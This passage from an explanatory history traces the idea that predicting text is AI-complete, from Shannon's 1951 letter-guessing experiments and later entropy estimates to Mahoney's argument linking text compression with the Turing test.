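# History of the claim that language modeling is AI-complete

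## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Language modeling is the task of predicting text, such as the word that comes after "Maria's train left at ten past nine and the journey took two hours, so she arrived at ten past". The word is "eleven", and to find it a reader has to know how clocks work and add two to nine. Because human writing draws on nearly everything people know and can work out, some researchers concluded that a program able to predict all of it as well as possible would need general intelligence, the ability to handle the whole range of problems that people handle. They therefore call language modeling "AI-complete". The argument took shape in the 1990s, building on the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 measurements of how well people guess the next letter of a text. Researchers were still disputing it in 2026.

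### Predicting text and scoring the prediction

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. It usually does this one step at a time, by predicting each next character, word or token from what precedes it. A token is the unit of text that a modern language model predicts, often a whole word and often only part of one, so that "unpredictable" might come as "un", "predict" and "able". The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, where the bar means "given":

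P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Researchers score a model by the probability p it gave to the symbol that actually came next. The score is log₂(1/p) bits, and lower is better. Suppose the word after "ten past" is "eleven". A model that reflects only the fact that some daytime hour tends to follow "ten past" might spread its probability evenly over eight hours. It gives "eleven" a probability of 1/8 and scores 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions single out one of eight equal possibilities. A better model gives "eleven" a probability of 1/2 and scores 1 bit. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would score 0 bits. One that gave it a probability of 0 would have an infinite score, which is why real models keep a little probability on everything. The bits for successive symbols add because their probabilities multiply, so a symbol at 1/8 followed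 by one at 1/2 gives a total of 4 bits.

A model's cross-entropy on a long text is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode the text using the model's probabilities. No model can get this average below the entropy of the source that the text comes from. Suppose a toy language uses the letter A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, with no other pattern. The best possible model uses exactly those probabilities. An A then takes 1 bit and a B or a C takes 2, so the average is 1.5 bits per letter, which is the entropy of the language. A model that swaps the probabilities of A and C (1/4 for A, 1/2 for C) averages 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits come from its wrong probabilities, and only a model with the right ones reaches the entropy.

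A perfect model of the toy language gives each possible next letter the correct probability, but it still can't predict with certainty which letter comes next. Similarly, predicting English "as well as possible" in the claim means reaching a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of English, which doesn't require guessing every word correctly.

The entropy of English is the lowest average number of bits per character that can encode English text. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows the true probabilities and English isn't a single source (contracts are more predictable than poems). Researchers can estimate an upper limit on it by measuring any model's cross-entropy on text the model has not seen before.

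Bits per character is the unit used to compare people, compression programs and models. Someone who knows no English and treats the 26 letters and the space as equally likely scores log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character. Scores per token must be converted first. For example, 10 bits per token is 2 bits per character on text whose tokens average five characters. Even then, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same or very similar text.

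Lossless compression means encoding a text in fewer bits in such a way that the original can be restored exactly. Its tie to prediction is easiest to see in a method called arithmetic coding:

- Start with the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first symbols, each getting a share equal to its probability under the model.
- Keep the share of the symbol that actually occurs, divide that share among the possible second symbols in the same way, and go on to the end of the text.
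- The width of the final stretch is the probability of the whole text. Write down a binary number that picks out this stretch.

Good predictions leave a wide stretch, which takes few digits to pick out, just as a country takes a shorter address than a house. A text with probability 1/16 needs about 4 bits, as in the scoring rule above, and the method adds at most about 2 bits to the whole text, however long it is. The receiver recovers the text by running the same model and making the same divisions. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Conversely, any compressor that stores a text in k bits can be treated as a predictor that gave the text a probability of 2⁻ᵏ.

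A fair compression contest on a fixed file has to count the size of the program as well as the compressed text, because the receiver needs the program and the model it contains to recover the original. Otherwise, a program with the whole text stored inside it could "compress" that text to almost nothing.

Another difficulty is that spelling, grammar and stock phrases determine most of a model's score, while the words that require reasoning determine only a small part. At 1 bit per character, a page of a thousand characters takes a thousand bits to encode. Learning enough arithmetic to raise the probability of "eleven" from 1/8 to 1/2 saves 2 of those bits, or 0.2 percent. Supporters of the claim can point to the small part that requires reasoning, while sceptics can answer that a very good score may come almost entirely from the rest.

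### Where the word "AI-complete" comes from

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, filling in an enormous sudoku may take a very long time, but checking a finished one is fast. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can quickly convert any problem in NP into a case of it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP.

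Accounts usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with carrying the idea over to AI in the 1980s, but the evidence for this is weaker than how often it is repeated suggests. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), cites an online encyclopedia for it. Written uses are easier to trace. In his 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others.

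In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, John Mallery (1988), who worked in political science and in the AI laboratory at MIT, asked whether computers could help people analyse foreign policy. Programs for that purpose needed a lot of text, which human assistants had to rephrase before a program could parse it. In a footnote (in a copy dated May 1994), he remarked that natural language processing was AI-complete because a full solution to it would require a full solution to AI. Elsewhere in the paper, he argued that language is this demanding because what a speaker means depends on the speaker's goals and the situation, so a program can't look meanings up in a table fixed in advance. He applied the label only to the full solution, and expected a series of ever better partial programs that would need less and less rephrasing by people.

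In 1991 Eric Raymond added *AI-complete* to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry describes an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" human-level machine intelligence and which is, "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are matching human vision and matching the human ability to understand and speak a language. According to the entry, both look like separate modules, but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The 2003 version has nearly the same wording, with the year changed.

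A year after Raymond's entry, Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* argued that a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system, because understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge. Yampolskiy quotes this argument.

When these writers applied the term "AI-complete" to language, they were thinking of programs that understand language. The claim about language modeling also assumes that predicting text as well as possible requires understanding it. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

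### AI-hard, AI-complete and the attempt at a theorem

People often use the two words interchangeably, but the model in complexity theory keeps them apart. A problem is AI-hard if solving it would also solve the other central problems of AI. It is AI-complete if it is AI-hard and a general intelligence could in turn solve it. The Jargon File's "presupposes" covers only the demand for intelligence, which makes it closer to AI-hard. The definition on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk, requires solving the problem to be equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence, and so runs in both directions. (Matt Mahoney, who made the case for text compression, chose "AI-hard".)

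Yampolskiy tried to define the slang term mathematically. He starts from an imaginary device, the Human Oracle, that can compute anything a human mind can. Its strongest version pools the abilities of everyone alive, and another version gives the average human answer. An "AI problem" is any problem that the Human Oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time procedure (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) can convert every other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it.

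His candidate for the first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a written conversation. People can do this, and an examiner can pose any problem as a question and expect the Human Oracle's solution as the answer. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position can't encode arbitrary questions. By his definitions, programming is AI-hard, because a perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing a program that replies as a person would. But people can't carry out every programming assignment, so programming falls outside the class of AI problems.

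This is a useful way of sorting problems, but it is not a theorem like the results about NP-completeness. Unlike NP, the set of things that some human mind can do has no exact definition, and it changes with education and with who is alive. The Turing test argument also assumes that the machine's answers match the Human Oracle's, but a machine could pass for an ordinary person by saying it does not know the answer to a hard physics question. According to Yampolskiy, Luis von Ahn and colleagues used an earlier definition in 2003, which counted an AI problem as hard if a share of humans could solve it, no current program could, and the AI community agreed that a solution was hard to find. A weakness of that definition is that it depends on what the AI community believes at the time.

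Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete problem, and language models now translate. This may be a sign that these models have a good deal of general intelligence, or that translation at a useful level never needed it. Problems can be proved NP-complete, but no comparable proof exists for AI-completeness that could settle the question. According to LessWrong, the term "AI-complete" mostly conveys "the qualitative difficulty of a problem".

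### Three claims under one name

People who call language modeling AI-complete may have any of three things in mind.

The hardness claim is that predicting text as well as possible requires general intelligence. For example, the text might be an exam paper with the answers printed at the back. Anyone who can reliably predict the answers in new papers in every subject can do what the exams test.

The learnability claim is that training an actual model to predict text will in practice produce that intelligence. For example, predicting the last digits of the line "4,317 × 2,806 = 12,113,502" takes multiplication. A model trained on a great deal of text might learn to multiply, or it might learn that a number follows an equals sign and improve its predictions on other text instead. The outcome depends on training methods, data and computing power, and only experiments can determine it.

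According to the ceiling claim, predicting text can take more ability than the people who wrote it had. A ship's officer who records the air pressure in the log every hour only has to read a dial. Predicting the next entry as accurately as the earlier ones allow requires forecasting the weather, and the best forecast may be beyond the ability of anyone on board. If this claim is right, "AI-hard" is a better term for language modeling than "AI-complete" under Yampolskiy's definitions, since no human could do the task as well as possible.

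None of these claims implies another. A task can require general intelligence even if training falls far short of it, so hardness doesn't imply learnability. The reverse doesn't hold either, because a process can produce more than its goal requires. For example, natural selection favors reproduction, which bacteria manage without intelligence, but it also produced people.

The hardness claim could be true even if the ceiling is low. Whatever a very good human reader fails to predict might be pure chance, in which case further ability would not improve prediction. The ceiling could also be high while the hardness claim is false. On a collection of only ships' logs, the best possible predictor would do much better than the logs' writers, but a narrow weather program might be enough to reach that level. The ceiling and learnability claims can also be true or false separately. The task may reward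 skill beyond any human's without real models ever acquiring it, or training may bring a model to human level on a task that rewards nothing further.

People's attitudes depend on which of these claims they accept. Someone who accepts hardness but rejects learnability has a reason to doubt that machines will ever predict text very well. Someone who accepts both has a reason to expect a great deal from simply training larger models. For someone who also accepts the ceiling claim, that expectation is a reason to worry about where the training will lead.

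## Shannon's guessing game and the entropy of English, 1951 to 1992

All three claims compare machines with people, so they need a measure of how well people predict text. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper had founded information theory, provided the first one in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had people guess passages one letter at a time, and from their guesses he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who has seen the preceding 100 letters. Later writers treated the upper figure as the score at which a machine would match a person, although Shannon was only trying to estimate the entropy of English.

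### Why Shannon used people

One way to estimate the entropy of English is to count how often letters and sequences of letters occur. Shannon worked mostly with 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits per symbol. Accounting for how often each symbol occurs lowers the estimate to 4.03 bits, accounting for the preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and accounting for the two preceding letters lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had to stop there because he had no tables for longer sequences.

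For whole words, Shannon used the known regularity that the nth most common English word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n. These probabilities add up to 1 at the 8,727th word, so he ended the list there and calculated an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. Dividing this by the average length of a word, including the space after it, gives 2.14 bits per symbol.

Counts like these cover single words or a few letters at most, so they miss the grammar of a sentence and the topic of a page. Someone who speaks the language already knows many of these longer patterns, and Shannon wrote that such a person "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". He therefore had people predict the text and estimated the entropy from their mistakes.

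### The guessing experiments

In the first experiment, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the correct letter after each guess and keeping the text so far in view. The passage had 129 characters, counting spaces, and the subject guessed 89 of them (69 percent) correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a text can continue in more ways. For example, the subject missed the first three letters of "reading" and then guessed the rest of "reading lamp" without a mistake.

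Shannon wrote down a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each wrong one, so "reading lamp" became "rea" and nine dashes. He pointed out that this reduced text contains the same information as the original, even though most of the passage seems to be missing. He imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guess in every situation. Given only the reduced text, the twin could restore the whole passage by guessing at each dash and copying the letters everywhere else. This is lossless compression with a person as the model. Like arithmetic coding, it works because sender and receiver make the same predictions.

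Shannon noted that the subject could write down in advance a guess for every possible sequence of N letters. Two copies of that list, one at each end of a telegraph line, could then replace the subject and the twin.

In a second version of the experiment, the subject kept guessing until they found the right letter, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each one took. One passage of 102 characters began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject found 79 characters at the first guess, 8 at the second, 3 at the third, and 2 each at the fourth and fifth, while the other 8 took more than five guesses. In "motorcycle", the "m" took seven guesses, the "c" after "motor" took four, and every other letter took one. According to Shannon, a good subject typically does about this well on ordinary literary English, and somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry.

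To find out how much the preceding text helps, Shannon then took 100 random 15-letter samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter from the start and could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In a similar test, the subject saw the 100 preceding letters. Shannon also tried the task backwards, with the subject guessing the letter before the visible ones. People found this much harder but scored only slightly lower, with 66 correct first guesses against 70 in the forward direction.

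### From guesses to bits

A guess number is less informative than a probability. Someone who guesses "e" first may be almost certain of it or may only slightly prefer it to "a", but the guess number is the same either way. Shannon therefore derived a lower and an upper bound on the entropy instead of a single value.

Imagine an ideal guesser, who always names the letters in order of their true probability. Let qᵢ be the share of letters that this guesser finds at the i-th guess. The entropy F of the next letter, given the letters already known, then satisfies

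Σ i · (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) · log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

where both sums run over i from 1 to 27. For example, suppose the guesser is right at the first guess 80 percent of the time and at the second and third 10 percent each.

The upper bound comes from encoding each guess number according to how often it occurs overall. A "1" takes 0.32 bits, and a "2" or a "3" takes 3.32, so the average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. Some places in a text are easier to guess than others, and a code that took this into account could be shorter, so the entropy can't be higher than 0.92 bits.

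For the lower bound, Shannon assumed that places in the text differ in difficulty as much as the guess frequencies allow. At each place, some number of letters are equally likely and all others are impossible. To produce the frequencies in the example, 70 percent of places must have one possible letter and 30 percent must have three. The entropy is 0 bits at the first kind of place and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the second. The first guess is then right at all of the easy places and a third of the hard ones, which gives the required 80 percent. The average entropy is 0.3 × 1.58, or about 0.48 bits. In the formula, only the term for i = 3 is above zero.

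The same record of guesses could therefore come from either of two texts, one with nearly twice the entropy of the other, and more guessing would not close the gap. The table below gives some of Shannon's results for the Jefferson samples, with bounds in bits per character. He calculated the first two rows from frequency tables and used a human subject for the rest.

| Letters known | Right at first guess | Lower bound | Upper bound |
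|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

### How firm the 1.3 and 0.6 are

Both bounds rise between five and six known letters, although knowing more of the text can't make the next letter less predictable for an ideal guesser. With only a hundred guesses per row, chance can easily cause such a jump. Shannon averaged the smallest counts together to reduce the effect and warned that considerable sampling error remained. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney recalculated the last row from the published counts and got bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 bits without smoothing, and 0.68 and 1.43 bits with a rough smoothing of his own. Smoothing the same hundred guesses by one person can thus move the upper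 bound by almost 0.2 bits.

The upper bound holds for any guesser, but Shannon's proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal one, and people sometimes guess a less likely letter before a more likely one. These mistakes raise the calculated lower bound and could in principle push it above the true entropy. However, the letters possible at a given place are hardly ever equally likely, so the formula gives a figure below the true entropy even for an ideal guesser. Rough calculations convinced Shannon that this second error more than makes up for the first, and he was reasonably confident of both bounds apart from sampling error.

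The choice of text is another problem. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, a 1996 paper by Teahan and Cleary, quotes the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, who objected that Shannon's passage was much too short and that no sample can be shown to represent English. Shannon had partly conceded this. He thought that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further, but said that the figures become more erratic at such lengths and depend more on the type of text.

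Shannon's data do not show how far the entropy would fall with more than 100 letters known. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's plot with logarithmic scales on both axes and extended the trend. According to Dębowski's *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (2018), Hilberg concluded that the total information in a text grows only with about the square root of its length. A text four times as long would then contain only twice as much information. The average per letter would shrink towards zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost everything. Dębowski calls this implication dubious but finds a weaker version reasonable, in which the total is a fixed number of bits per letter plus a square-root-like term. Even in that version, predictions keep improving slowly as more text becomes available.

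### What Shannon claimed about prediction

Shannon wanted to know how compactly English can be encoded, and he did not write in his 1951 paper that predicting text requires intelligence, understanding or reasoning. He credited his subjects with knowledge of the statistics of English, meaning familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. When he replaced the twin with a list of guesses, which a device can look up without any intelligence, he presented this as a way of eliminating the human element.

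He also wrote that good prediction generally requires only a fairly small number N of preceding letters, which would keep the list finite and perhaps manageable. His own results make that doubtful, since the share of correct first guesses rose from 60 percent with 14 letters known to 80 percent with 100. A complete list would have about 10²⁰ entries for 14 letters and about 10¹⁴³ for 100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No one could build such a list or collect enough text to fill it in. A real device would have to work out guesses for sequences nobody has written before, as people do all the time. This point could support the later argument that prediction requires intelligence, but Shannon didn't draw that conclusion.

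Shannon's experiments don't show how the subjects made their guesses. The subject who completed "reading lamp" may have been thinking about what people put on a desk in a dim room, or may simply have known that "lamp" often follows "reading", and the record would be the same row of dashes in either case.

### Betting on the next letter

The number of guesses a person needs does not show how confident they were. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, captured this confidence by having subjects bet. A subject starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 possible next symbols. The subject gets back 27 times the stake on the correct symbol, loses the other stakes, and bets the new capital on the following symbol.

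Someone who knows nothing and bets 1/27 on each symbol always ends up with the same capital. Someone who bets half on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by 13.5. In the long run, the best strategy is to divide the money in proportion to the probabilities of the symbols, so a good gambler's bets reveal the gambler's probabilities. If Sₙ is the capital after n symbols, the estimate of the entropy is

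log₂ 27 − (1/n) · log₂ Sₙ

The first gambler's estimate is 4.75 bits. The second, who always bets half their money on the correct symbol, gets 4.75 − 3.75, or 1 bit, the same as the cross-entropy of a model that gives each correct symbol a probability of 1/2. Real subjects don't know the true probabilities, so in the long run their estimates are upper bounds on the entropy.

The text again came from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Twelve Stanford students and professors each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters of it. Their individual scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. When Cover and King combined the bets as if a committee had placed them, the score fell to 1.25, better than any individual's. At that rate, the starting capital of 1 grows to about 10⁷⁹ over the 75 characters.

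Other ways of combining the subjects' results give slightly different figures, which explains why accounts of the experiment disagree. Lecture notes by Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, give 1.34 bits, the value that follows from the subjects' average winnings. Cover and King summarized their result as approximately 1.3 bits and took it as agreement with Shannon.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because both experiments used the same book and very little of it. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, tested how much entropy varies from sentence to sentence, using five 75-character passages from Jane Austen's novels. For each position in a passage, a computer found the longest string starting there that also appeared in the preceding text, about 2.3 million characters of her work. Longer matches mean more predictable text. The estimates ran from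 1.25 to 1.84 bits, so a single passage of the length Cover and King used may be far from typical even of its own author. Differences between books were larger, with samples of 500,000 characters giving 0.92 bits for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. Cover and King had already noted that English has many sources, each with its own entropy.

Betting also depends on how well people judge probabilities. According to Mahoney, people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which would make the estimate too high. To avoid this problem, he returned to Shannon's game with a computer program as the player. The program's exact cross-entropy is known, so he could see where it falls between the game's lower and upper bounds. On Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character and the true value was 2.06, about 63 percent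 of the way from the lower bound to the upper. When the program had read only the first 10,000 characters, the true value lay 91 percent of the way up. Since it moved towards the lower bound as the program improved, he assumed that for people it would lie less than 60 percent of the way up, which put the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less. That assumption is a guess, because his program looked at only the five preceding letters and nobody knows whether the trend continues as far as a human reader.

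Earlier human estimates were higher. Kontoyiannis lists a 1968 study by Jamison and Jamison that used Shannon's method and got 1.65 bits. Differences in subjects and passages may explain much of the gap.

A low human score shows that the text is at least that predictable, but a better predictor might score lower still. The committee's 1.25 beat the best individual's 1.29, so no single person was predicting as well as possible. For the ceiling claim, the open question is how far below 1.25 an ideal predictor would score, and experiments on people can't answer it.

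### IBM's trigram model and the challenge to linguists

Until 1992, the well-known low estimates of the entropy of English came from experiments with people. That year, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues published one from a computer model in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They worked at IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights on speech recognition and machine translation, which use language models to choose between possible wordings.

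Their trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. To estimate the probability of "eleven" after "ten past", the model uses how often "eleven" follows "ten past" in its training text. Many valid three-word sequences never occur there, so the model takes a weighted average of four estimates: the word's frequency after the two preceding words, its frequency after the last word alone, its overall frequency, and an equal share for every word in the vocabulary. The first estimate gets most of the weight when the two preceding words are common in the training text, and the other three get most of it when they are rare.

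The training text came to 583 million words from 18 sources, including news agencies, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, depositions from a court case involving IBM, office mail and Sherlock Holmes stories. The test text was the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 documents printed in 1961. (The corpus is named after Brown University, not the paper's first author.) Brown and colleagues stressed that the model must not use the test text in any way, since a model that had memorized it would get a perfect score.

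The model had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, instead of Shannon's 27. It did so in stages, choosing the words, then their spelling, then capitals, then spacing. It needed 1.75 bits per character in total, including 1.61 for the choice of words. Standard compression software of the time needed 4.43 on the same corpus. Brown and colleagues considered their figure statistically more reliable than the human estimates, which came from at most a few hundred letters. But they thought that people probably predict better than the model does.

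They called the trigram model "almost moronic" as an account of language. It captures local patterns through sheer quantity of data, but it doesn't account for meaning, how sentences connect, or most of grammar. In the sentence about Maria's train, a trigram model predicts the word after "ten past" from those two words alone. It can't use the departure time or the length of the journey, so it can't do the addition however much text it is trained on.

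Brown and colleagues described their paper as a "gauntlet" thrown down before computational linguists. Anyone could get the Brown Corpus, the calculation was affordable on a modest budget, and scoring by the character meant that competitors didn't have to agree on a vocabulary. Brown and colleagues hoped for a series of bounds, each lower than the last, and expected linguists' work on meaning and grammar to help produce them. The contest gave the hardness claim a practical form, since a program with knowledge of meaning should win if that knowledge improves prediction. But they also mentioned that training on more text was a simpler way to improve the score. Their challenge didn't depend on which approach would bring larger gains, though this became central to the later dispute over the learnability claim.

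### How near machines had come by 1996

Four years later, Teahan and Cleary argued that the gap between machines and people was smaller than the published figures suggested. Programs of their type typically scored about 2.4 bits per character, against Shannon's 1.3 and Cover and King's 1.25. But the programs started with no knowledge of English and had to predict full text with capitals and punctuation, usually from a different book than the one used to test people. The human subjects had a lifetime of reading experience and only 27 symbols to choose from.

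Teahan and Cleary's program used prediction by partial matching (PPM). It counts which characters have followed each short sequence, such as the last five letters, and combines these counts with those for shorter sequences to predict the next character. To make the comparison fair, they scanned all six volumes of Malone's biography of Jefferson, including the one Shannon used, and reduced the text to letters and spaces. They trained the program on everything except the last chapter of the first volume and tested it on that chapter, which has about 46,000 characters.

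Without training, the program needed 2.40 bits per character on the chapter. Training on Malone's other 1.1 million words brought this down to 1.60. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols lowered it to 1.49, and adding a collection of Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered it to 1.46. Adding the whole Brown Corpus instead helped less (1.48), even though it nearly doubled the amount of training text, because its text was not closely related to the chapter.

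Teahan and Cleary concluded that machines could perform in the range of people. The evidence for this is mixed. The program's 1.46 bits is close to Shannon's upper bound, but Shannon didn't record which passages he used, so the two figures come from different parts of the book. The comparison is direct on the passage from Cover and King's experiment, where the program scored 1.73. This is within the individual range of 1.29 to 1.90, but worse than the average subject's score of about 1.59 and far from the committee's 1.25. The program had also been trained on a million words by the same author on the same subject. However, Teahan and Cleary calculated from research on language learning that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 and 550 million words, far more than the program was trained on.

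They saw no reason why machines shouldn't eventually do better than people, since a machine keeps more accurate statistics. But they thought people use meaning and context that were out of reach for the programs of the time, so they were pessimistic about dramatic improvements in purely character-based models.

In a term paper for Thomas Cover's course at Stanford the same year, Kontoyiannis gave a similar explanation of why people still predicted text better than machines. Machines looked back only a few letters or words, whereas people follow a plot for hundreds of pages. People also understand what they read. A reader who sees that a book begins with "The Bible" knows that a phrase from modern geometry won't appear in the middle, while a model that only counts words still gives it some probability.

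Kontoyiannis also reported a remark by Cover that comes much closer to the hardness claim than anything in Shannon's paper. Cover said that once a computer compresses text as well as the best human can, we should say that it "understands the text". By this standard, a human-level score is sufficient evidence of understanding, whatever method the computer uses. Kontoyiannis did not go that far. He thought it was generally accepted that purely statistical models miss the part of language that corresponds to understanding. He asked how many bits that part is worth and whether faster machines with larger memories could make up for it with better statistics, but he had no answer to either question.

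## Mahoney's argument that text compression is harder than the Turing test, 1999 to 2006

Cover gave no argument for his remark that a computer "understands" a text once it compresses it as well as the best human. Matt Mahoney, then a doctoral student at the Florida Institute of Technology, offered one in a one-page paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He claimed that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the Turing test. If so, researchers could track progress in AI by measuring how far programs shrink a standard file, which gives a number rather than the Turing test's pass or fail.

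David Dowe had already connected compression with the Turing test in 1997. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), he wanted to keep the test but also require that, of two programs giving the same answers, the more compressed one be judged more intelligent. Mahoney's proposal instead rewards a short encoding of what people write.

### Winning the imitation game without matching a person

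In the imitation game, as Turing called his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to tell them apart. Mahoney described the game with three probability distributions over the possible answers to the judge's questions. L is the distribution of the human's answers, M is the distribution of the machine's, and J is what the judge expects a human to answer. The judge's average surprise at the machine is

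H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) · log₂ J(x)

where the sum runs over all answers x. This is a cross-entropy in which the judge plays the part of the model and the contestant's answers are the text. The judge takes the less surprising contestant for the human, so the machine wins when H_J(M) < H_J(L).

Suppose the judge asks "Tea or coffee?" and knows that people answer "tea" 70 percent of the time. Then L and J are both (0.7, 0.3). The human's answers surprise the judge by 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits on average. A machine that always answers "tea" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so it wins even though it doesn't copy the human's behavior.

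In compression, the text is the human's answers rather than the machine's, and the machine's probabilities determine the length of the code. A machine that gives "coffee" a probability of 0 can't encode it. The table compares four machines on both tasks.

| Machine's distribution (tea, coffee) | Judge's surprise at the machine, in bits | Bits the machine needs per human answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.51 | infinite |
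| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Optimal compression requires the machine's probability distribution over answers, M, to equal the human distribution, L. The imitation game does not, because a machine's answers are least surprising when it always gives the most likely human answer.

The machine can win even more easily if the judge is wrong about how people answer. If the judge expects "coffee" 70 percent of the time, the human's score rises to 1.37 bits, and even a machine that answers by coin toss wins with 1.13. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) recounts one such mistake, in which a judge failed a human contestant for knowing too much about Shakespeare.

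The weak point in this argument is that the judge always picks the less surprising contestant, even though real people are sometimes surprising. Over ten questions like the one about tea, the machine gives the likelier answer every time, but a human would do so with a probability of only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. A better judge would ask after each answer whether a human or a machine was more likely to have given it, and add up the evidence. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, a later essay, describes the judge as running this kind of step-by-step statistical test. If the judge wants odds of 32 to 1 and knows how the machine behaves, identifying the machine that always says "tea" takes about ten questions on average, and identifying the one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 takes about thirty. According to the essay, halving a model's avoidable prediction error doubles the time the judge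 needs to identify it.

If a conversation with such a judge has no length limit, the machine needs M = L, and the imitation game is no easier than compressing conversations. Mahoney's ranking of compression as the harder task is still right for any test that ends after a few minutes, because M then only has to be close enough to L.

### Seven compressors and two novels

Mahoney's mathematical argument concerns answers to a judge's questions, but compression programs work on ordinary text. He connected the two by observing that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___". He presented this as plausible and did not try to prove it.

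He then measured the gap between compression programs and human performance. He reduced *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* to letters and spaces and compressed them with seven programs at their strongest settings. The best, rkive, needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice* and 1.94 on Hardy. No program reached 1.3, the upper bound he took from Shannon and from Cover and King. However, the programs started each novel without prior training on English, a disadvantage that Teahan and Cleary had tried to remove three years earlier. The human scores also came from a different book.

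Programs of this kind use the text they have already processed to predict what follows. To measure how much this helps, he compressed Hardy's novel whole and then as two separate halves. The program that gained most, szip, compressed the whole novel to about 95 percent of the combined size of the compressed halves. Programs that compressed better also tended to gain more from the earlier text, although szip ranked only third in compression.

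In another experiment, Mahoney damaged the text in three ways to find out which regularities each program was using. He swapped letters within words to break spelling, swapped words to break grammar, and swapped phrases to break meaning. All the swaps are reversible, so the damaged file contains as much information as the original. A program that only counts single letters compresses both versions equally well, but one that relies on word order produces a larger file when words are swapped. Damage to grammar and meaning worsened compression most for the programs that compressed best, which he took as a sign that they made more use of both.

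That reading is generous, because swapping two phrases also changes which letters are next to each other at the edges of the phrases, and this worsens the results of a program that only counts short letter sequences. The test can't separate the loss of meaning from the loss of these local patterns. Seven years later, Mahoney wrote that none of the common compression methods modeled text beyond the level of words.

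A year after the paper, Mahoney made a stronger claim in his note on Shannon's game, writing that predicting text as well as a human "is equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". But in 1996 Ronald Rosenfeld had reported 1.22 bits per character for a model trained on hundreds of megabytes of text, slightly below the 1.25 of Cover and King's committee. Mahoney admitted that it was unclear whether the problem had been solved, because the human benchmark was uncertain. He revised his estimate of the entropy of English to 1.1 bits or less, which the models of the time could not reach. He had independent reasons for the revision, but a reader could fairly ask what score would have persuaded him that a machine had matched people.

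### From the probability of a text to a conversation

Mahoney set out the argument at length in 2006 in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. In it, he explained why he and the sponsors of the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia, expected compression to advance AI. He revised the page in July 2009 without changing the argument.

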